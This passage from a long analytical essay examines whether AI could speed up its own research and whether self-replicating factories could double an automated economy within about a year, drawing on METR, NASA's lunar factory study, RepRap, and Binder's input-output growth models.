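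METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up is some evidence against the tightest of these limits, since AI labour is still far from unlimited. The evidence isn't strong, because the low end of the range is 1.3 and the training compute that METR ruled out as the explanation is different from compute for experiments. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

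People who expect a software explosion can reply that better software allows more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. On this view, a rise in A increases the supply of both experiments and researchers, so the bottleneck eases as progress continues.

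The reply works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less well for ideas that behave differently in large ones, because large-scale tests stay expensive. Companies tend to spend their savings on making the largest models even larger.

A better researcher could also learn more from each experiment by choosing the right ones and dropping bad ideas early. That would help a lot, but it depends on the kind of judgment at which AI was weakest in METR's tests.

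Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has provided evidence for both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the growth of AI abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A software explosion would need this kind of progress, which does not come mainly from ever larger training runs. But the researchers who found those algorithms had many chips to experiment on, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

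His figure also affects how far software could improve before reaching a limit. Davidson and colleagues put the room for improvement at about 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings, in a note they call rough. They assumed that a future model trained with 10^29 operations would be about as capable as a person, whose lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, a gap of five orders of magnitude. They added between 4 and 12 more for ways learning could improve on the human brain, and took the middle of the resulting range.

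If a model trained with 10^26 operations matched a person, the gap would be two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total would fall to about 10. Companies would already have used up some of the expected gains to get there. Ten orders of magnitude is still 33 doublings, so a loop with r above 1 would have plenty of room to accelerate.

### What would settle the question

An AI company could run a fairly simple experiment in which it gives several research teams the same problems and the same chips but different numbers of AI researchers, then repeats the test with the same number of AI researchers and different numbers of chips. The first comparison would show how much extra labour helps by itself, and the second would show how much a shortage of experiments slows progress. Historical data can't easily separate these two effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)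 likewise calls for economists to measure the return to research away from steady growth and to find ways to include research taste in their models.

Acceleration during the next year or two will be hard to interpret, because progress should speed up even if r is well below 1 while AI is still replacing slower and more expensive human labour. The evidence will be clearer once AI does nearly all the research and that one-time gain is over. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that near-full automation could plausibly arrive at the end of 2027. If each equal improvement then takes less time than the last, without faster growth in compute, r is above 1 over that range. If each takes as long as the last or longer, the software loop is too weak to run away by itself, though AI might still be improving several times as fast as it did under human researchers.

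Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Generation times that shrank from months to weeks would be a warning even if each new model were only slightly better than the last. If they stayed at three months, there could be no finite-time singularity for as long as that lasted, but growth could still be extremely fast if the gains were large.

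Publishing what Anthropic redacted would help sooner than any of this. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena it.

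## Whether machines can make all of their own parts

Even if AI becomes very good at research, something still has to build what it designs. An industrial explosion needs a set of machines that can do all the building, and nobody has made such a set yet. The idea is logically sound, though, and engineers have built several machines that can do part of the building.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Many people once thought that a self-copying machine was a contradiction. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study, lists some of their reasons. One was that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, just as an assembly line can build cars but no number of cars could build an assembly line. Another was that a machine working from a description of itself would need that description to contain a copy of the description, which would have to contain another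 copy, and so on for ever.

In the late 1940s John von Neumann got round both objections with a design that has four parts.

1. The constructor builds whatever machine its instructions describe.
2. The copier duplicates instructions without acting on them.
3. The controller switches the other two on and off.
4. The instructions describe the constructor, the copier and the controller.

To reproduce, the controller starts the constructor, which follows the instructions to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the instructions for the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, they don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would lead to an endless regress. Later copies inherit any accidental change in the instructions, so a line of such machines could become more complex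 over time.

Living cells work in much the same way. Some of their molecules read genes to build proteins, and others copy the genes. Von Neumann devised his scheme several years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

John von Neumann proved that his design for a self-copying machine worked on an imaginary grid of squares, each with 29 possible states and changing according to the states of its neighbours. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first complete version of the machine in 1995, on a grid with 32 states. Its body took up 6,329 squares and its instructions 145,315. It needed 63 billion steps to copy itself, which would have taken two years at a thousand steps a second, so they published it without having seen it reproduce. A modern desktop computer can run all the steps in minutes.

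This settles the logical question, but it has little bearing on engineering, because any square in the grid can turn into any part. Von Neumann also described, less formally, a physical machine that floats in a sea of spare parts, picks them up one by one, checks each against its instructions and attaches the right ones. NASA's team pointed out that this machine is given parts that are already quite advanced. In the extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" just by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. Judging a self-copying machine therefore requires knowing what people supplied.

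### The last few percent

NASA's team divided closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply, into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can extract every material and make every part, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the work. A fully closed factory would still take in ore and sunlight, but it would do all the processing itself. If people on Earth steered a factory's robots by radio, the factory would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts.

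Engineers call the imported parts "vitamins", because a body also needs small amounts of things it cannot make. Even a small share of imports ties the factory's growth to its supplier's. In the table, a 100-tonne factory is meant to double every year. The last column shows how much it could add each year if its supplier sent at most 5 tonnes a year.

| Closure by mass | Imports for the first copy | Imports needed in year 10 | Yearly growth on 5 tonnes of imports |
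|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 2,560 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 512 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 51 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| 100% | none | none | no limit from imports |

At 95 percent closure, 5 tonnes a year of vitamins, the parts the factory can't make itself, is enough for the first doubling. After that, the same supply limits the factory to adding 100 tonnes a year, so its growth is linear. A stockpile only delays this. A thousand tonnes of vitamins would last for between seven and eight doublings, and ten thousand tonnes would last for only about three more.

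The share of its own mass that a factory can make can also be misleading, because the hardest parts to make are often very light. A factory might make 99 percent of its own mass and still depend on outside suppliers for every chip.

Closing the gaps is difficult because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose that each kind of part on the list requires, on average, m new kinds of parts in the machines that make it. A list that starts with N kinds then grows to

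N × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = N/(1 − m)

if m is below 1. At m = 0.5 the list doubles, and at 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. At 1 or above it never ends. We know that the list does end somewhere, because the world's existing machines, with people's help, make all the world's machines. NASA's team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed early attempt at an answer was a design for a factory on the Moon, which the same team produced in ten weeks in the summer of 1980. A spacecraft would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Some robots would pave a site 120 metres across by melting the soil with focused sunlight, and others would dig up soil for a chemical plant to extract materials from. The factory would turn these materials into parts and assemble them into machines, under a roof of solar cells that grew with it. The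 factory was supposed to make another 100 tonnes of its own components each year.

The 100 tonnes and the year were trial values, not calculated results. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the study, explain that 100 tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and lay between earlier estimates for similar machines. They chose a year for similar reasons. They then estimated the mass and power of each subsystem and found nothing that ruled the target out. Their power estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and they called their numbers "only crude estimates". Copying the factory in a year was therefore a target, though the study is sometimes cited as if it were a finding.

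The often-cited figure of 90 to 96 percent closure also needs care, because it comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 percent might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

The team calculated how much lunar soil a replicating factory would have to process to get every chemical element it needed. The amount depends on how many elements the designers use.

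| What the factory must supply | Elements | Soil per tonne of product | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 tonnes | 4,500 tonnes |
| The average mix of non-fuel materials Americans use | 28 | 1,631 tonnes | 163,100 tonnes |
| The full range American industry uses | 84 | 2,984 tonnes | 298,400 tonnes |

In all three cases, 14 tonnes of soil or less would supply more than 90 percent of the material for a tonne of product. Most of the digging is for the last few percent, because a handful of elements are very rare in lunar soil. Replacing a rare metal with a common one therefore saves a great deal of work.

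This calculation covers only elements. Silicon makes up a fifth of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, but having silicon is only a small part of making a computer chip. The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle and that partial closure might be more practical in the near term.

Later designers have mostly settled for partial closure too. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes carrying some components from Earth because the machines that print electronics, optics and solar panels are large, heavy and complex. It also cites the poor state of AI, but that reason is less convincing now than it was in 2020. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) concludes that metal 3D printing and new ways of processing materials have made replication "with vitamin resources more realistic than ever", where "vitamins" are parts supplied from outside.

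### What engineers have built

The best-known self-copying machine is RepRap, a desktop printer that builds objects from melted plastic. Edward Sells, who helped develop it at the University of Bath, reports in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009) that the printer made a set of its own parts, which he assembled into a working copy. The copy then made one of its own parts. This mattered because a line of machines that lost a little precision in every generation would eventually stop working, but one part from one copy is a very small test.

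RepRap made 48 percent of its own parts, by number and excluding fasteners. Sells thought that a redesign could soon raise this to 67 percent, and that three new print heads might raise it to 94 percent. He expected that RepRap would not be able to make its motors, cables, heating element and some of its electronics until the far future. The RepRap project's website later gave a figure of 70 percent, and the project planned printers that would make their own circuitry but not their own chips.

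RepRap printers spread quickly at first. Jones, Haufe and colleagues estimated in *RepRap* (2011) that there were about 4,500 after two and a half years. But hardly any owners print printers for other people, according to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), because a mass-produced machine costs much less than one that a hobbyist prints and assembles. A compact replicator on Earth has to compete with specialised factories, and RepRap could not match their prices. It would have had a better chance on the Moon, which has no such factories.

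Other machines copy themselves from modules that people have built. At Cornell University in 2005, a robot made of four identical cubes stacked four more into a copy of itself within minutes. Each cube had its own motor and electronics, and the researchers placed the cubes where the robot could reach them, an arrangement very close to von Neumann's sea of parts.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Columbia University that allows more varied shapes. Its robots are made of bars 28 centimetres long that can stretch by half their length and have magnets at both ends. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined together, crawled off a ledge and folded into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it two thirds faster on a slope. In another demonstration,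 one robot helped a flat arrangement of bars become a second pyramid.

The researchers allow such robots only energy and robot parts as outside help. The robots must therefore do all the assembly, but the parts can be manufactured for them. In this case, people made every bar, including its batteries. A person also controlled the bars from a keyboard, so the system lacked information closure as well.

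Xenobots are clusters of living frog cells about a millimetre across. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, showed that these clusters can push loose cells into piles, which develop into new clusters that move in the same way. A natural, ball-shaped xenobot has about 3,000 cells, and its line usually dies out after one generation. A computer program tested billions of shapes in simulation and found one like Pac-Man that produced four generations of descendants, according to Brown (2021), in *Team builds first living robots that can reproduce*. However, xenobots do not make the cells they assemble. The researchers put loose stem cells into the dish, and each cell is far more complex than anything the xenobot does with it.

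The engineer Alex Ellery, of Carleton University in Canada, is trying to start further back, with raw materials. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he argues that a lunar replicator needs closure of nearly 100 percent and must make both its own parts and the tools that make them. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) presents his later design, starting with a list of materials available on the Moon, then describes how a factory would extract and purify them and print the main components.

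Ellery concentrates on electric motors because almost every machine in such a factory needs them, from the digger to the printer. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes a motor whose rotor, magnets and coils the group 3D-printed by various methods. It ran, but poorly, because the group could not pack the copper in the coils tightly enough. People assembled it by hand, and the rotor was made from a commercial plastic containing iron particles.

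Electronics are further off. Ellery says in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* that making modern solid-state electronics would be "virtually impossible on the moon", and he has looked at vacuum tubes, the bulky switches used in 1940s computers, as a substitute. Yet *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), which builds largely on his work, calls self-replication "a near-term capability for humanity", and a hand-assembled motor that runs poorly is weak evidence for that. The paper also argues that today's language models are poorly suited to controlling such a machine because they did not learn by sensing and moving in the physical world.

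### The parts of a small drone

A drone shows how these gaps affect a simple product. The masses below are invented but realistic for a one-kilogram drone. The last column describes what a small automated factory could do today with materials it buys.

| Part | Mass | Could a local factory make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and propellers | 300 g | Yes, by printing or moulding plastic |
| Motors without magnets | 170 g | Yes, with ordinary machines for cutting steel and winding wire |
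| Circuit boards without chips | 60 g | Yes, if they are fairly simple |
| Magnets | 30 g | Yes, from magnetic powder, but not from ore |
| Battery | 400 g | It could assemble packs, but the cells need a specialised plant |
| Camera | 30 g | No, because the sensor is a chip and the lens needs precision optics |
| Chips | 10 g | No |

If the factory buys its battery cells, cameras and chips, it makes 56 percent of the drone by mass. If a neighbouring plant makes the battery cells, the share rises to 96 percent, leaving only 40 grams of cameras and chips to buy per drone. One tonne of these parts would be enough for 25,000 drones, so someone who only wants a lot of drones could stockpile the parts instead of making them.

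But to copy itself, the factory would have to make not only drones but also its printers, its winding machines and the robots that tend them, all of which contain motors and chips too. The table also leaves out the refineries, smelters and chemical plants that supply the plastic, copper and magnetic powder. If the factory had to start from ore and oil, its closure would fall close to zero.

Designers can make some parts easier to produce by accepting a worse drone. Ferrite magnets, for instance, need no rare-earth metals, but a motor that uses them has to be larger and heavier to provide the same turning force, which shortens the drone's flight time. Chips allow no such compromise, because a flight computer built from vacuum tubes would be too heavy for any drone to lift. A replicating industry therefore has to include chip plants or trade with someone who has them, and how quickly it could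 double depends largely on how quickly chip production could grow.

### Robots that build robots

Plans for robots that build other robots date back to at least the 1970s, when a study for the Japanese government proposed a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750. One of its stated goals was "self-reproduction". In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots almost without human help. Freitas and Zachary reported that it would need 100 supervisors for a first-year output worth about $70 million. Fanuc expected to produce $300 million worth a year within five years, with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would have needed.

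Using robots to assemble robots did not cause explosive growth, because assembly is only one step in a long chain. The metals, bearings, motors and chips came from industries that employed many people, and demand for robots was limited by what they could do. Forethought noted in 2025 that the number of robots in the world had most recently taken six years to double. That is respectable growth for an industry, but much slower than doubling every year.

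Humanoid robots are supposed to change this by doing the jobs that ordinary industrial robots can't. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) reported Musk's claim that Tesla would produce millions of its Optimus robots in the coming years. Musk expects robots to take over nearly all physical work. Barclays forecasts that the market for humanoids will reach $200 billion by 2035, and Morgan Stanley forecasts $5 trillion by 2050.

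Forethought estimated in 2025 that a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At those prices, the Barclays figure of $200 billion would pay for about 1.3 to 6.7 million robots. That would be a big industry, but the forecasts are about what customers might buy and don't show that robots would build other robots.

RJ Scaringe, the chief executive of the electric carmaker Rivian, thinks it is a mistake to give factory robots a human shape, because people evolved that shape for reasons that have nothing to do with manufacturing. Other experts compared humanoids to a car built to look like a mechanical horse. Scaringe also chairs a company that makes factory robots, so he has his own products to sell. He is probably right about new factories, where designers can fit the building to the machines, but less so about existing ones.

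Neither side's case is much evidence for or against closure, because a factory full of excellent robots of any shape can still depend on outside suppliers for bearings. A steady fall in the human work that goes into a robot across its whole supply chain, including the mine, the chip plant and the repair shop, would be better evidence of progress towards closure. A fall in final assembly labour alone, which Fanuc was already promising in 1980, would be much weaker evidence.

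### The dispute over molecular machines

Drexler's desktop factory would avoid this long supply chain by building things from molecules. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that this was impossible.

Smalley began by calculating that a single molecular robot placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to assemble the roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms in 30 grams of a typical product. Such robots would therefore be useless unless they could first make a vast number of copies of themselves.

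He then argued that such robots could not work at all. A chemical reaction involves several atoms around the place where a bond forms, so a robot would need several "fingers" to control them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and stay attached when the robot tried to release it.

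Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a machine brings a reactive molecule to the right place, where it reacts without separate control of every atom. Biology was his main evidence that this is possible. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in every cell, join molecules in a programmed order, and the size and stickiness of their parts do not prevent it.

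In letters published in 2003, Smalley accepted that ribosomes and enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they do it in water. Living things make wood, bone and muscle this way, but not steel, copper or silicon crystals. Smalley argued that Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they worked like enzymes, and would need a new kind of chemistry if they worked without water. Drexler answered that they would work without water, like a factory in which conveyors and arms move molecules from one station to the next.

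Smalley's argument about fingers ruled out a machine that Drexler had not designed. His argument about water was stronger, because it showed that biology proves little about dry machines that build with hard materials. Drexler had calculations for such machines but no working example, and nobody has built one since.

Biology is still very strong evidence for the more modest claim that a compact system can have nearly complete closure, since a plant builds itself from air, water, sunlight and small amounts of dissolved minerals. But a plant's ingredients arrive as a gas or already dissolved, while a factory has to dig up solid rock, break it apart and purify what it finds, which takes far more energy. So a plant's closure doesn't show that a system that makes motors and chips can be small.

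The industrial explosion that Binder describes doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it uses only ordinary mines and factories. Molecular machines matter mainly to the nanotechnology stage that Davidson and Hadshar imagine coming last.

### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence that machines can make all of their own parts would be a factory that does so. Engineers could supply a site with ore or standard raw materials, energy and software, then record everything else it receives from outside, including spare parts and help from technicians and remote operators. The site would have to build a working copy of every machine in it, and those copies would have to build another complete set. The second generation is essential because the first could rely on tools and spare parts that people had left behind, and because small errors in precision may show up only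 when the copies start making copies.

Engineers should report closure by mass, cost and number of parts, at least. A factory that makes 98 percent of its own mass but spends half its budget on imported chips is still far from full closure. They should also report human hours, since an automated plant that needs an electrician every week doesn't have information closure.

Smaller tests could come much sooner. Ellery's group could print the parts of a motor, have a robot assemble them, and use the motor to drive the printer that makes the next one. A robot company could keep people off the floor for a year while its machines build and repair a complete production line for robots. A chip plant would be the hardest test of this kind, because its equipment comes from some of the most specialised factories in the world.

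Engineers could get evidence about whether full closure is feasible before finishing the factory by counting the new kinds of parts that each round of machines needs. If that number fell with each round, the parts list would be converging, and full closure would mostly take money and time. If every gap they closed opened another of about the same size, a compact replicator would be out of reach, and the smallest self-copying system might have to be roughly as large as a big country's industry.

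## How fast a fully automated industry could double

Even a self-copying system as large as a country's industry could grow quickly, because its doubling time depends on how fast its machines can reproduce themselves, not on how many there are. The published estimates all assume full automation. Most are close to one year per doubling, but different assumptions can shorten that to four months or lengthen it to five years.

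### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates in their note for Forethought, both of which assume today's machinery and plenty of AI to run it.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value, meaning their sales minus what they spent on materials and other inputs. If all that value consisted of new factories, manufacturers would double their buildings and equipment in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think the gains from robots working day and night would more than offset the cost of the robots and construction delays. They also think better management by AI might make the equipment two to four times as productive, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

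The two-year figure assumes that new factories sit idle until the doubling is complete. If each one started work as soon as it was built, growth would compound at 48 percent a year and the doubling would take 1.4 years. But some of the value added has to replace worn-out machines, and the estimate leaves out the power stations and mines that factories depend on.

The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months.

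That price includes only a small part of the robot factory's cost, which the owner spreads over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in about one year, and their share of each robot's cost would rise tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would take over the office work that people now do to make robots.

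They are right to trust this method less than the first, because it measures how quickly an investor gets their money back at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but he estimates that the whole economy would take about a year to double. A robot can pay for itself long before industry has made the steel, motors and factory space for another one.

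### The von Neumann growth rate

A better estimate has to count everything that goes into a new machine, including the machines that made its materials. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from the others. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth an economy of interdependent industries can sustain.

A simple example is an economy that makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can either smelt 10 tonnes of steel or turn 10 tonnes of steel into another machine. Someone with 100 machines does best to put 50 on each job. They produce 500 tonnes of steel and 50 new machines, so the number of machines grows by 50 percent a year. If 80 machines smelted steel, the other 20 could build only 20 new ones, and most of the steel would go unused. Growth would be just as slow with 80 machines building,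 because the other 20 would smelt only enough steel for 20 new ones.

The von Neumann growth rate is the growth rate with the best split when all output is reinvested. In this economy it is 0.5 a year, or 0.4 if a tenth of the machines wear out every year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, an economy growing at rate g doubles in 0.693/g years, which is 1.4 years at a rate of 0.5 and 1.7 years at 0.4.

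For hundreds of industries, the same calculation takes the form

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The von Neumann rate is the largest g for which some mix of outputs balances the equation. In the example, producing one machine a year occupies both a builder and the smelter that supplies it. B includes both, which gives g = 1/2.

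*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of posts, solved this equation for about 400 American industries using production methods from 2017. The table converts his growth rates to doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
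| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New factories and equipment take time to start work | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Owners consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still have to cool. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

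His headline figure of about a year leaves out consumption. If owners reinvested half of what they produced, output would double every 20 months. Forethought has acknowledged that its estimates also assume no consumption. Americans now consume about four fifths of output, and Forethought said that doublings would take five times as long at that share.

The results are also more sensitive to the cost of robots and computing than Binder's later essay suggests. Binder writes there that a tenfold rise in that cost wouldn't significantly affect growth. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and AI labour ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time by about 70 percent, from 0.9 to 1.5 years, if plants run around the clock.

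### The first doubling

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix. In Binder's calculation, machinery makes up 17 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy but about 1 percent in the United States. Metal production would have to rise from 0.6 to 6.7 percent of US output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. This shift would take time because restaurants, hospitals and houses can't quickly be converted into steelworks.

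Binder therefore expects overall production to take several years to first double. Machinery and metal output could double within months because they start from so little. Electricity would take about four years, because it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive, and then about two more years to double again. During the boom, investors would bid up the prices of machines and construction, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might go to work in factories.

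The timing of the boom depends only weakly on how much is invested. In a simplified version of Binder's model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 percent a year, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent a year, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because the robot economy grows exponentially and can make up the difference in about seven doublings.

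This is good evidence that an industrial explosion would not need a whole society to commit to it, but only if the robot economy can make all of its own parts.

### Production methods for machines

Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling is based on factories that companies designed for human workers at human wages. He also estimated how much faster growth could be if owners chose production methods to suit an automated economy, using only existing or older technology. His central range is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

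He is most confident about removing what only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This alone shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to about 9.5. Owners could also bring ordinary plants closer to the standard of the best ones.

A less obvious change is to build things that don't last. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasted thirty years. For most of that time, the machine's output would be tiny compared with that of the machines built since, so a cheaper, less durable one would be a better buy.

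Because robots would make labour cheap, an automated industry might also double faster by returning to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. For seventy years American companies have saved labour by using more machinery. With free labour, the economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because a steel mill with fifty workers tied up less equipment per tonne than one with five.

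These figures are much less reliable than the yearly doubling. Nobody has measured how much companies could cut the cost of most kinds of equipment before it stopped working. Binder's upper limits on that saving are estimates that the AI model Claude made by going through the parts of each kind of equipment. Old recipes are also hard to compare with new ones, since a machine tool from 1947 can't do everything that a modern one can.

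### Waiting for factories to open

Growth also depends on how long a new factory takes to start work. Suppose each machine produces k new machines a year, and each new one begins working τ years later. If K is the number at work, then

dK/dt = k × K(t − τ)

because the machines that start work today are the ones that the smaller stock of τ years ago produced. If K grows exponentially at rate g, that earlier stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), which gives

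g = k × e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a delay means more lost output when growth is faster. The table gives the doubling time in years for two values of k.

| Lag (τ) | k = 0.8 a year | k = 1.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 6 months | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| 2 years | 1.84 | 1.28 |
| 5 years | 2.88 | 2.16 |

A lag slows growth but never stops it. Even with a five-year lag, the stock of machines doubles in under three years. Lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Doubling k halves the doubling time when there is no lag, but shortens it by only a quarter when the lag is five years. Binder's range of four to eight months therefore requires quick construction as well as efficient production.

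The relevant lag is about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, a lag of under three months. Binder assumes robot crews could make such speeds normal. That seems reasonable for a car factory on flat land, but less so for a dam or a chip plant.

### Chip factories

The formula treats all machines alike, but some are much harder to make than others. Chip factories are probably the biggest obstacle to doubling every year.

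In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only about 0.5 percent of output. If chip plants took two years to open while everything else doubled every year, companies would have to start building each plant when the economy was a quarter of the size it would be when the plant opened. This would be expensive, but the economy could easily afford to overspend on such a small sector. Binder is therefore sceptical that chips would limit the growth rate, although he has not studied them in detail.

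His tables are not well suited to the question. The figures for equipment needs cover only about 70 broad industry groups, so a chip plant gets the average for the whole electronics industry, although chip plants are unusually expensive for what they produce. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy that can make everything by American methods, but it imports the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns from the Netherlands.

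An input that makes up a small share of costs can also limit how fast the industry grows. More money can buy a second chip plant, but it may not quickly provide the engineers, mirrors and years of practice needed to make the plant's equipment. AI might do the engineers' work, but the practice is harder to supply because people gain much of it by running a plant and finding out why the chips fail.

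The number of chips the economy would need is also uncertain. Binder assumes that an installed server costing $425,000 could do the thinking of about 130 workers, which comes to roughly $3,300 of hardware per worker. He bases this on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed a hundred times as much computing power as the central estimate, the hardware would cost about $330,000 per worker, and computing would become one of the largest industries in the robot economy.

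Motor controllers and sensors can use older chip designs that many more factories can make. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore limit the number of AI workers more than the number of simple machines, and owners could respond by having each AI system supervise more equipment.

### Electricity, averages and demand

Switching from fossil fuels to other sources of electricity would slow growth even if there were no shortage of sites or materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of 0.9 years with fossil fuels at present costs. At costs projected for 2030, it gives 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries. All three figures are for plants running around the clock, before allowing for lags. The solar case includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough for a reliable supply.

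Energy payback, the time a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as it took to make, limits how fast a solar-powered industry can double. Published estimates range from one to four years. Doubling can take less time than payback, because new panels can start contributing before the old ones have generated the energy used to make them. If all their energy went into making more panels, a one-year payback would allow a doubling in about eight months, and a four-year payback in 2.8 years. The reader who proposed this limit in an online discussion of the Forethought note treated the payback time itself as the minimum, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. A real factory would need longer than these calculated times because it has to power everything else too. The limit applies to present technology, and future panels could need much less energy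 to make.

More broadly, input-output tables describe averages near present conditions. They record what the average steelworks bought in 2017, which may be a poor guide to what the next thousand will need. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting five years ahead for an economy run by people. Binder's scenario multiplies the machinery industry's share of output by sixteen and then keeps the whole economy doubling.

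The errors could make the estimated doubling time too long or too short. The thousandth steelworks might cost less because builders had learned from the first 999, or more because the best sites and most experienced suppliers were already taken. The tables are good enough to show that ordinary industrial equipment can reproduce its own value in a year or two, but not to distinguish reliably between a doubling time of nine months and one of two years.

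Demand affects growth through the share of output that owners reinvest. Binder expects competition to keep that share high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would produce about twice as much after two years. By the same arithmetic, it would produce about 55 times as much after ten. People in a country without rivals might well prefer to take a large part of the output as houses and holidays.

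### What the AI build-out shows

AI hardware is the best current example of how quickly money can expand a difficult industry. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant.

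Data centres have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. The power figure is more relevant to factories because it more closely reflects the physical size of the site, while computing capacity also rises when chips improve.

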